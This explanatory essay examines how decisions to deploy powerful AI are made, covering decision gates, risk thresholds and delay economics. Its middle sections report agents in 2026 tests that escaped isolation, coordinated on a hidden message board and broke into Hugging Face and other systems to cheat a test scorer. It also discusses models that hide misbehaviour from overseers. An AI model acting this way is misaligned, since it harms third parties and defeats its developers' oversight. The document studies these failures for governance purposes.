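# Institutions for deciding whether to deploy increasingly powerful AI

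## What a deployment decision is and why the developer alone may get it wrong

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to perform tasks such as answering questions or writing code. The company that builds a model, its developer, makes a deployment decision when it chooses whether to put the model to use, who may use it and on what conditions. Until 2026, developers in the United States made these decisions largely by themselves. As models grow more capable, a wrong decision can do more harm, and some researchers believe that harm could eventually include human extinction.

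Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) places deployment at the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence in the real world, though it concedes that this is often gradual. A company can deploy a system by using it internally, for instance to write code or help with research, or by releasing it to people outside the company, whether a few partners or the general public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. Outsiders see little of that stage. Companies have become more open about releases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that far less is known about how they decide on internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a system is released to outsiders.

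A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. It gives up those powers if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download these open weights, run the model privately and retrain it, including to strip out its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can undo the release. They also say that openness lets outside researchers examine the model directly, lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, and makes users less dependent on a handful of suppliers.

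A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold because the boundary moves as the technology improves. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies the term to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A fixed number is easier to enforce, but this one will eventually cover models well behind the frontier.

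Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One route to it is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The likelihood of these outcomes is badly contested. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes estimates of existential risk from AI by 1,321 AI researchers. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of estimates ranging from 0% to 70%.

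### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the name "deployment problem" to the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to having their own. He imagines a company with good reason to think it is about to develop an extraordinarily powerful system. If the company deploys hastily, it may cause a global catastrophe, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system instead, which he calls inaction risk. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers.

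Karnofsky starts from three premises. The first is that AI that can automate most scientific and technological work may arrive this century. The second is that such systems may acquire goals of their own and overpower humanity unless their makers take special care. The third is that it may be hard to tell whether a given system is dangerous, because training it out of bad behaviour might only teach it to wait to misbehave until nobody can stop it. Someone who rejects any of the three will find the dilemma much milder. If tests were dependable, for example, the company could wait until its system passed them, and its only remaining difficulty would be its rivals.

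He argues against careful developers stopping, because the least careful would then end up with the most powerful systems. He wants careful developers and governments together to be able to "contain" the careless ones, by preventing them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. He thinks this may take powerful AI of their own, for example to find and repair security holes before a hostile system exploits them. In theory, then, a developer should deploy once the risk of holding back exceeds the risk of going ahead.

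Karnofsky saw that the rule is simple to state and very easy to abuse. To apply it, a company must estimate how safe its own system is, and how dangerous and how near everyone else's systems are. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to conclude that its own system is safer and that it should therefore deploy first, and its competitors can reason the same way.

### Most of the harm falls on others

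A developer collects much of the gain from a successful deployment but bears only part of the loss from a disastrous one. Suppose, for illustration, that a release would earn a company $20 billion and carries a 1% chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion and its expected net gain is $15 billion. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion. Without making any error in its calculations, the company could therefore profit in expectation from a release that leaves society worse off, unless the release brings everyone else at least $80 billion in benefits.

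Safety work can even make this worse for a while. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not yet safe enough for society to benefit. Developers keep an obviously unreliable system in the laboratory because no customer would want it, but they release it once safety work has made it reliable enough to sell.

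Carlsmith doubts that the risk of extinction is enough to align a company's interests with everyone else's, even though extinction would kill its executives and their families too. Any single deployment may add only slightly to the total risk, and people have often accepted some risk of death for power, glory or a scientific result. He does accept that this shared danger makes AI unlike climate change, where the people responsible for emissions suffer little and late.

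Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that a disaster shared by all the racers may not restrain them at all. Tan models two rivals racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first. In a simplified form, let V be the value of going first, S the value of coming second, q the chance of catastrophe and D the harm it does to each rival. Going first is then worth V − qD, and coming second is worth S − qD, because a catastrophe caused by the winner ruins the loser as well. Since qD is the same in both cases, a rival choosing between them only compares V with S. A larger D makes deployment worse for both rivals but gives neither a reason to hold back. So the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", grows with the size of the disaster.

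The catastrophe cancels out only if the other side will deploy regardless and the danger is the same whoever goes first. If one rival's restraint would lead the other to hold back too, the catastrophe matters to the decision again. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. An agreement that would hold before a race may come too late once both sides are racing.

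Competition does not always reduce safety, either. Carlsmith points to pharmaceuticals, where being first is very profitable but law and liability have kept standards up. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Still, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics, including the hurried release of unsafe systems, at 16.6% on average. The pharmaceutical and aviation cases suggest that outside rules can correct a developer's incentives, but not that this will happen by itself.

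### The most optimistic developer decides for all

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, the most optimistic one could still deploy a system that the others judged too risky. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and all twenty live with the result. When each member of a group can act alone, the most favourable estimate determines what happens, even if the average estimate is sensible.

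The arithmetic is short. Let n developers each have the same dangerous system, or one much like it, and let each wrongly judge it safe with probability p, independently of the others. A developer gets the answer right with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases the system is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With one developer and p at 10%, the chance is 10%. With five it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%. Halving the individual error rate to 5% lowers the figure for five developers to 23%, which is still more than twice the risk from a single developer with a 10% error rate. Carlsmith expects the number of parties able to build such systems to grow unless someone acts to prevent it. The chance is therefore likely to rise with n even if every newcomer is as careful as the first developers, and some will probably be less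 careful.

In practice developers' errors are not independent, because developers use similar training methods and tests. If one misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10%, so with partly shared errors it is somewhere between 10% and 41%. But when all the developers make the same mistake, none is left to object.

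A developer that understands the curse can correct for it. Before acting on a favourable estimate, it should ask what it would believe if every other developer had looked at a comparable system and declined to release it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case in which the value of the action and the errors in judging it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The only party able to act should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two parties should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four about 1. This is a lot to ask of a company's board, which would have to lower its own sincere estimate because of competitors whose reasoning it has never seen.

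The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have done the world a great deal of good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed hand-washing on unwilling fellow doctors, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that a general habit of deferring to the group would further slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether universal deference would have improved history. The objection seems right against a norm covering all of life, but it has less force against one limited to a few dangerous technologies. The essay itself accepts that areas such as weapons warrant particular caution. Several readers replied that technology now has more global and irreversible effects than it used to, which makes past experience a weaker guide.

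The curse also applies in reverse when any one reviewer can block a system. If there are five reviewers and each independently blocks a safe system 10% of the time, a safe system will be blocked 41% of the time. Patients may then miss out on a medical discovery that would have helped them.

### When mistakes cannot be corrected

People made most technologies safe by trial and error. Aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and manufacturers changed the next design. This works when the harm from each failure is limited and people survive to learn from it. Carlsmith contrasts a failed bridge with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks a capable AI system that seeks power against its makers' wishes would resemble the virus, since it might copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

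Whether a developer can reverse a decision is a separate question from whether anyone can repair the harm. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but that will not recover data the model has already helped someone steal. Nobody can withdraw open weights, yet most open-weight models will never cause a disaster. The hardest cases are those in which the harm is permanent, because an institution cannot use its usual method of starting with a tolerable rule and tightening it after accidents. It has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur, and it cannot compensate the victims. A company can insure against a recurring 1% chance of a repairable accident, but fifty separate 1% chances of an irreparable one add up to about a 40% chance that it happens at least once.

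Many people who know the field think this picture fits very few real decisions, or none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known statement of the view that society can manage AI much as it managed earlier technologies. Carlsmith, though worried himself, lays out much of the case for this view. Companies have little use for systems that plainly disobey. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Weaker systems will probably misbehave before stronger ones do, while people can still stop them and learn from what happened, as when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Carlsmith calls such events warning shots, and he thinks humanity's efforts to correct course "might well" be enough to avert catastrophe. If that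 is right, holding systems back has a real downside, because it delays their benefits and the lessons that people can learn only by using the systems.

His doubts concern what happens as systems improve. Developers may fix the behaviour they observed without fixing its cause. For example, a system penalised for lying might learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour their developers would notice, so visible failures could become rarer while the danger stayed the same or grew. A record of few visible failures would then be weak evidence of safety. Nobody can yet say with confidence how often this will happen.

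For most releases the disagreement changes little, since both sides would let the developer go ahead, watch for trouble and correct it. It bears on the small number of systems whose first serious failure might be the last, and someone has to pick those out before deployment. Whoever takes on that task, in place of the developer or alongside it, will have to answer these questions:

- Which steps need a decision? If the most capable systems go to work inside the company first, a check at public release may come too late.
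- What standard must a system meet, and does someone have to show that it is safe or that it is dangerous?
- What evidence counts, when a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards?
- Who may refuse, and how many such people or bodies should there be, given that each added veto stops some dangerous systems and some safe ones?
- Who checks the developer's account, when the developer holds most of the information and has the most to gain from a favourable reading of it?

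## Choosing which steps need a formal decision

A developer makes many decisions between the start of training and the day anyone can download the model. A decision gate, a formal check that the system may not pass until a named person or body approves, could come before any of them. Most existing rules concentrate on one gate, at general release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want developers to record the earlier ones too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Hundreds of decisions are too many to review formally, so whoever designs the gates has to pick the few steps where the possible harm grows or the developer gives up some of its ability to turn back.

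| Step | What can go wrong | What the developer can still undo | What a gate costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The model acquires dangerous abilities or habits, or misbehaves during training itself | Nearly everything: it can stop the run and delete the weights | Idle computers and staff, and a ruling on a model that nobody can test yet |
| First internal use, including tests | The model damages the company's systems or gets out of them; thieves steal the weights | It can switch the model off, but harm to outsiders remains | Slower research, while rivals may carry on |
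| Access for selected partners | A partner misuses the model or lets others in | It can cut off a partner within hours | Everyone else waits, and the developer chooses who benefits |
| General release | Criminals use the model on a large scale; faults appear that no test revealed | It can withdraw the model, but not what people have already done with it | Lost revenue, and later benefits for the public |
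| Open weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model unseen | Nothing, once other people have copies | Outside researchers and small firms wait or go without |

Whether a gate is worth its cost depends largely on how much harm could happen before the next one. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous at a given step, c the chance that reviewers would notice, H the harm it would do before it reached the next gate, and D the cost of reviewing and delaying each system, including the safe ones. The gate pays for itself if

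p × c × H > D.

Suppose that one system in a thousand would cause $100 billion of damage while in use inside the company, and that reviewers would catch half of these systems. A gate before internal use would then justify delay costing up to $50 million for each system. If the damage could reach $10 trillion, the gate would justify delay costing up to $5 billion. Nobody has reliable figures at this stage for the probability of damage (p) or its size (H), and much of the disagreement about early gates is about those two numbers.

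Before a large training run, c is low because reviewers have no model to test and must extrapolate from smaller ones. But a developer can stop more cleanly at this point than at any later one. Two developers interrupted training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to deploy, but only after something had gone badly wrong. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training.

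### Why a gate at release comes too late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. During the tests they broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release, so requiring a formal decision only before public release would not have stopped it.

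OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the internet, but they got round both restrictions. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised the attack as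 wrong and refused to help, but over 90% of those active on the board during the attack took part.

The three investigators focused on the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had responded. Most public information about the oversight failures therefore comes from the company. OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, while models were still in training. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Their staff fixed the immediate fault and the tests resumed.

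OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. It was not running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate what the company could have done in July, since it has worked on its monitoring since then. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

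The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations group of 40 experts, took up the case in September. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concludes that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones. The brief does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

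Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel has turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which has a long record. They have a point about this incident, in which the harm was limited and the company responsible was easy to identify. But the dispute matters less for the choice of gates than it seems to, because someone should have had to approve the test conditions beforehand whether the fault lay in the model or in the management.

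Anthropic later discovered the same problem in its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations without permission.

These cases are hard to design a gate for. Developers run tests to gather evidence for later decisions, but they lower the safeguards to get an accurate measurement, which makes the test one of the riskier uses of a new model. Before the first test, reviewers can require proof that the test environment would contain the model even if it turned out to be much more capable than expected. They can also require that monitors are running and that a named person on duty has the power to stop the test. They cannot require proof that the model is safe, because the test is supposed to supply it.

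### Internal use

After testing a model, a developer usually uses it for its own coding and research. The model may then have access to valuable systems for months before outsiders see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one model at a time. This kind of periodic review doesn't delay any particular model, but it may find a problem only after the model has been in use for some time.

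The companies' own frameworks have covered internal use unevenly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability. Only models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

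Since the July incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, OpenAI has required its staff to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. For its Astra models, which may have critical hacking abilities, the rule covers all work with tools. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules make it more likely that staff will catch a model misbehaving, but they don't require anyone to approve the model before it starts work.

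The laws in force do not create one either. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state, by default every three months. The developer still decides whether to proceed. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models on the market. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company could therefore run a highly capable model on its own research for months without approval from any outside body.

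One reason for a gate here is that in July a model did serious harm to outsiders before any release. Another is that if a developer lets a model with a hidden flaw write training code or check the safety of its successor, the flaw may carry over into the next model, and withdrawing the first one would not remove it. A gate is also relatively easy to apply at this stage in one respect, since the developer still holds every copy and no customer depends on the system.

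However, "first internal use" is hard to define. Developers produce many experimental versions of a model, and use typically spreads from a few researchers to the whole company with no obvious starting point. A strict approval requirement would also delay safety researchers, who need the model to study it. Outside approval would expose trade secrets to more people, who could leak them. And a developer that waits six weeks at every new version could fall behind a rival that doesn't, even a less careful one.

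Most of these objections weaken if the gate applies to what a model may do instead of whether it exists. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend partly on the tools people connect to it. A company could let researchers study a new version in a sealed environment after quickly checking that the environment is secure. It would require a full decision before the model could change the company's main code, reach the internet or work unattended for long periods. Engineers can tell when they grant these permissions, but they may disagree about when a model became "used". The objection about rivals remains, and a single company cannot resolve it.

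### Selected partners: Claude Mythos Preview

By giving a few partners access, a developer can gather evidence from real use while keeping the number of possible misusers small. It can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public.

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. It could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's documentation. Defenders can use this ability to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class widely, according to a statement quoted in WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*.

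Anthropic instead gave access only for cybersecurity work, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a rival developer. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

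Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and the record on repairs is much weaker. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in that ledger by November, of which projects had fixed 217, or about one in 175. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

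VulnCheck sells security services, and its count covers only part of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without recording the repairs in the ledger. The true number of repairs is therefore higher, perhaps much higher, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Still, the ledger suggests that open-source software was short of people to check and repair flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes that shortage worse.

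The head start was also short. Project Glasswing began on 7 April. By 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos's capabilities, though this was a journalist's summary and not the result of a controlled comparison. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June. Its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about dangerous biology. Anthropic offered a second version, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

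So selected partners had exclusive access to a model of this class for at most nine weeks, and perhaps only four. That may have been long enough for a large company to repair its most exposed products, but it was too short for the projects in the ledger. A developer that withholds its own model still cannot control when the same ability becomes available elsewhere.

The later arrangement looks more durable because it does not depend on keeping a class of models from the public. Vetted users instead get a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still limits the successor to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. The arrangement depends on how well the public version's safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them, which the developer has to show before general release.

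A formal decision to give partners early access needs to cover how that stage will end as well as who gets in. If the purpose is to repair software, the developer could tie general release to the share of critical flaws that partners have fixed, and pay for some of the repairs. It would also have to justify its choice of partners, because a small hospital or a foreign water company may be as exposed as a launch partner and had no say in who would receive protection first.

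### General release and recall

Many people can misuse a model after general release, so the gate there remains important even if earlier ones have worked. It does not have to be perfect if the developer can take the model back. A hosted model is one that runs on computers under the control of the developer or a cloud company working with it. Every request from a user passes through those machines, and this makes a recall technically simple:

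1. The developer stops accepting requests for the model or sends them to an older one.
2. Any cloud companies that sell access do the same.
3. Staff shut down agents that are still at work.
4. The developer locks the weights away so that nobody can restart the model by mistake.

OpenAI took the last of these steps with the research model behind the July break-in. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026, when the US government also forced it to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. Because a developer can reverse a recall, an authority can reasonably order one on suspicion and lift it if the suspicion proves wrong. But it should not do so lightly, because customers may have built their own services on the model, and these can fail without warning unless an older model can take over.

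A recall also doesn't undo past harm. Criminals keep the attack software they have written with the model, and that software keeps running in other people's systems. During the July incident, the agents gained access to an application on the servers of a third company, Modal. Switching off the model would not by itself have closed off that access.

For a recall to work, someone must also notice the trouble in time. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Even a one-hour recall would have been little use before then. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. A developer could meet that demand by rehearsing a recall before release, including the step where staff have to recognise that they need one.

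### Open weights

None of the four steps works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, and cloud companies may agree not to run the model. Law-abiding users may comply, but anyone else can keep a private copy, even if the developer publishes a safer version.

A developer cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, yet people keep learning about the model for months afterwards. Users discover abilities that the tests missed, and researchers find new ways round the safeguards. This is a good reason to require a separate formal decision before publishing the weights, even for a model already approved for general release. The developer can first offer the model as a hosted service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI did something similar with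 its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when it published larger and larger versions over nine months.

Waiting delays the benefits of openness and may achieve little if an equally capable open model is already available, so reviewers should consider what the release would add to what people can already download. But a needless three-month wait delays use by only three months, while a mistaken release is permanent. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have abilities comparable to those of its July agents soon. OpenAI could quarantine its research model after the break-in because it held the only weights, and the publisher of an open model could not do the same.

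## Setting the standard a system must meet

The people who staff a decision gate need a rule for which systems are acceptable. They can limit what the system can do, limit the risk it poses, compare it with systems already available, or weigh its drawbacks against its benefits. Each approach requires a different measurement, and some are much harder to make than others.

### Four kinds of standard

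A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. Developers rely on capability thresholds more than any other kind because they can test for an ability directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, rated a model's ability to improve AI as "Critical" if the model could produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Training compute is even easier to measure but is a worse proxy. The paper recommends using a figure such as the European Union's 10^25 operations only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

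A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even experienced regulators disagree about large accidents, with limits for one that kills 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion.

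The figures proposed for AI are far higher. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that outside assessors should estimate the existential risk each company creates and that the government should cap it, for example at 1% a month (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A company that stayed at this limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and three such companies together about 30%. The group considers this an improvement because its worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Someone who puts the current risk at 1% a year would think the cap lets companies raise it greatly.

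Reviewers can instead ask how much a system adds to a danger that already exists, such as hacking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a goal of this type: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

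When a new system is judged against existing ones, the baseline can rise with each release. A standard that lets each new system add 10% to the risk from the best systems on the market would let ten successive releases multiply the risk by 2.6. If a developer may also count systems it expects its rivals to release, it can justify a reckless release by predicting that they will be reckless too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors.

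The last approach is to put harms and benefits into the same units. According to the economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, a safety measure that saves one life is worth up to $10 million. Shipping regulators took a ratio of deaths to economic benefit from aviation and estimated the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Still, a cost-benefit rule counts what people lose while a system is on hold, which a simple limit on capability or risk leaves out.

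### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a developer has finished a system and can release it now or spend three more months making it safer. The rule takes four steps to build:

1. If the developer releases now, the chance of catastrophe is p0. With L as the loss from a catastrophe, the expected loss is p0 × L.
2. If it waits, further work changes the chance to p1. Waiting therefore saves (p0 − p1) × L.
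3. Meanwhile a less careful rival may cause the catastrophe. If waiting adds r to the chance of that, the saving shrinks to (p0 − p1 − r) × L.
4. Waiting also has a cost, D, which includes the developer's lost revenue and whatever the public would have gained from earlier use.

Waiting is worth it if

(p0 − p1 − r) × L > D.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, each life counts as $1 million, and the delay costs $10 billion. L is then $8 quadrillion and D/L is 0.00000125, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk by more than 1.25 in a million. At the American value of $10 million a life, this threshold would be a tenth as large, and counting future generations would lower it further.

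Nobody can measure the risk from an AI system that precisely. Aviation engineers can support a figure like one in a billion because they know how often parts fail. If an aircraft has three independent systems and needs only one, and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers have no parts with known failure rates from which to calculate the risk. They would need about 2.4 million trials without a failure to show, by trials alone and with 95% confidence, that a chance is below 1.25 in a million, and they can't run trials in which a failure would mean human extinction. Expert estimates vary too widely to provide this precision. The AI Futures Project's figure is 75%, while Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10% and a forecasting group that put AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. These figures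 cover different periods and outcomes, but the gap between 5% and 75% is 560,000 times as large as 1.25 in a million.

Such precision would be unnecessary if everyone agreed that waiting helped. A reduction of just 1 in 10,000 would be 80 times what the example requires. The $10 billion therefore hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether p0 − p1 − r is positive or negative. Suppose three months of work would cut the developer's own risk from 0.3% to 0.1%:

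| Risk that waiting adds through rivals (r) | Change in total risk if the developer waits | Value of waiting, after the $10 billion cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1% (rivals slow down too) | Falls by 0.3 points | About +$24 trillion | Wait |
| 0 | Falls by 0.2 points | About +$16 trillion | Wait |
| 0.1% | Falls by 0.1 points | About +$8 trillion | Wait |
| 0.3% | Rises by 0.1 points | About −$8 trillion | Release now |

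A developer eager to release will find it easy to believe that r is large, so reviewers should get the estimate from someone else. The estimate should also depend on the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, r should be small for a three-month delay and much larger for a two-year delay.

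The cost of delay can also be far above $10 billion. About 60 million people die each year. If a system would quickly halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, a loss of $30 trillion at the same value per life. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points, 3,000 times the reduction needed when delay costs $10 billion. Few systems could plausibly bring benefits that large, but the most powerful ones might, and they are also the most likely to be dangerous.

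### Economic models of delay

Economists have studied parts of this problem in more detail. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector of their model economy can switch from the old technology to the new one. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back and continue to suffer damage. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it looks less likely with every quiet year. A sector should switch once

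yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster occurs if it is, and η is the chance that the sector becomes unable to switch back. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and caution would have no value.

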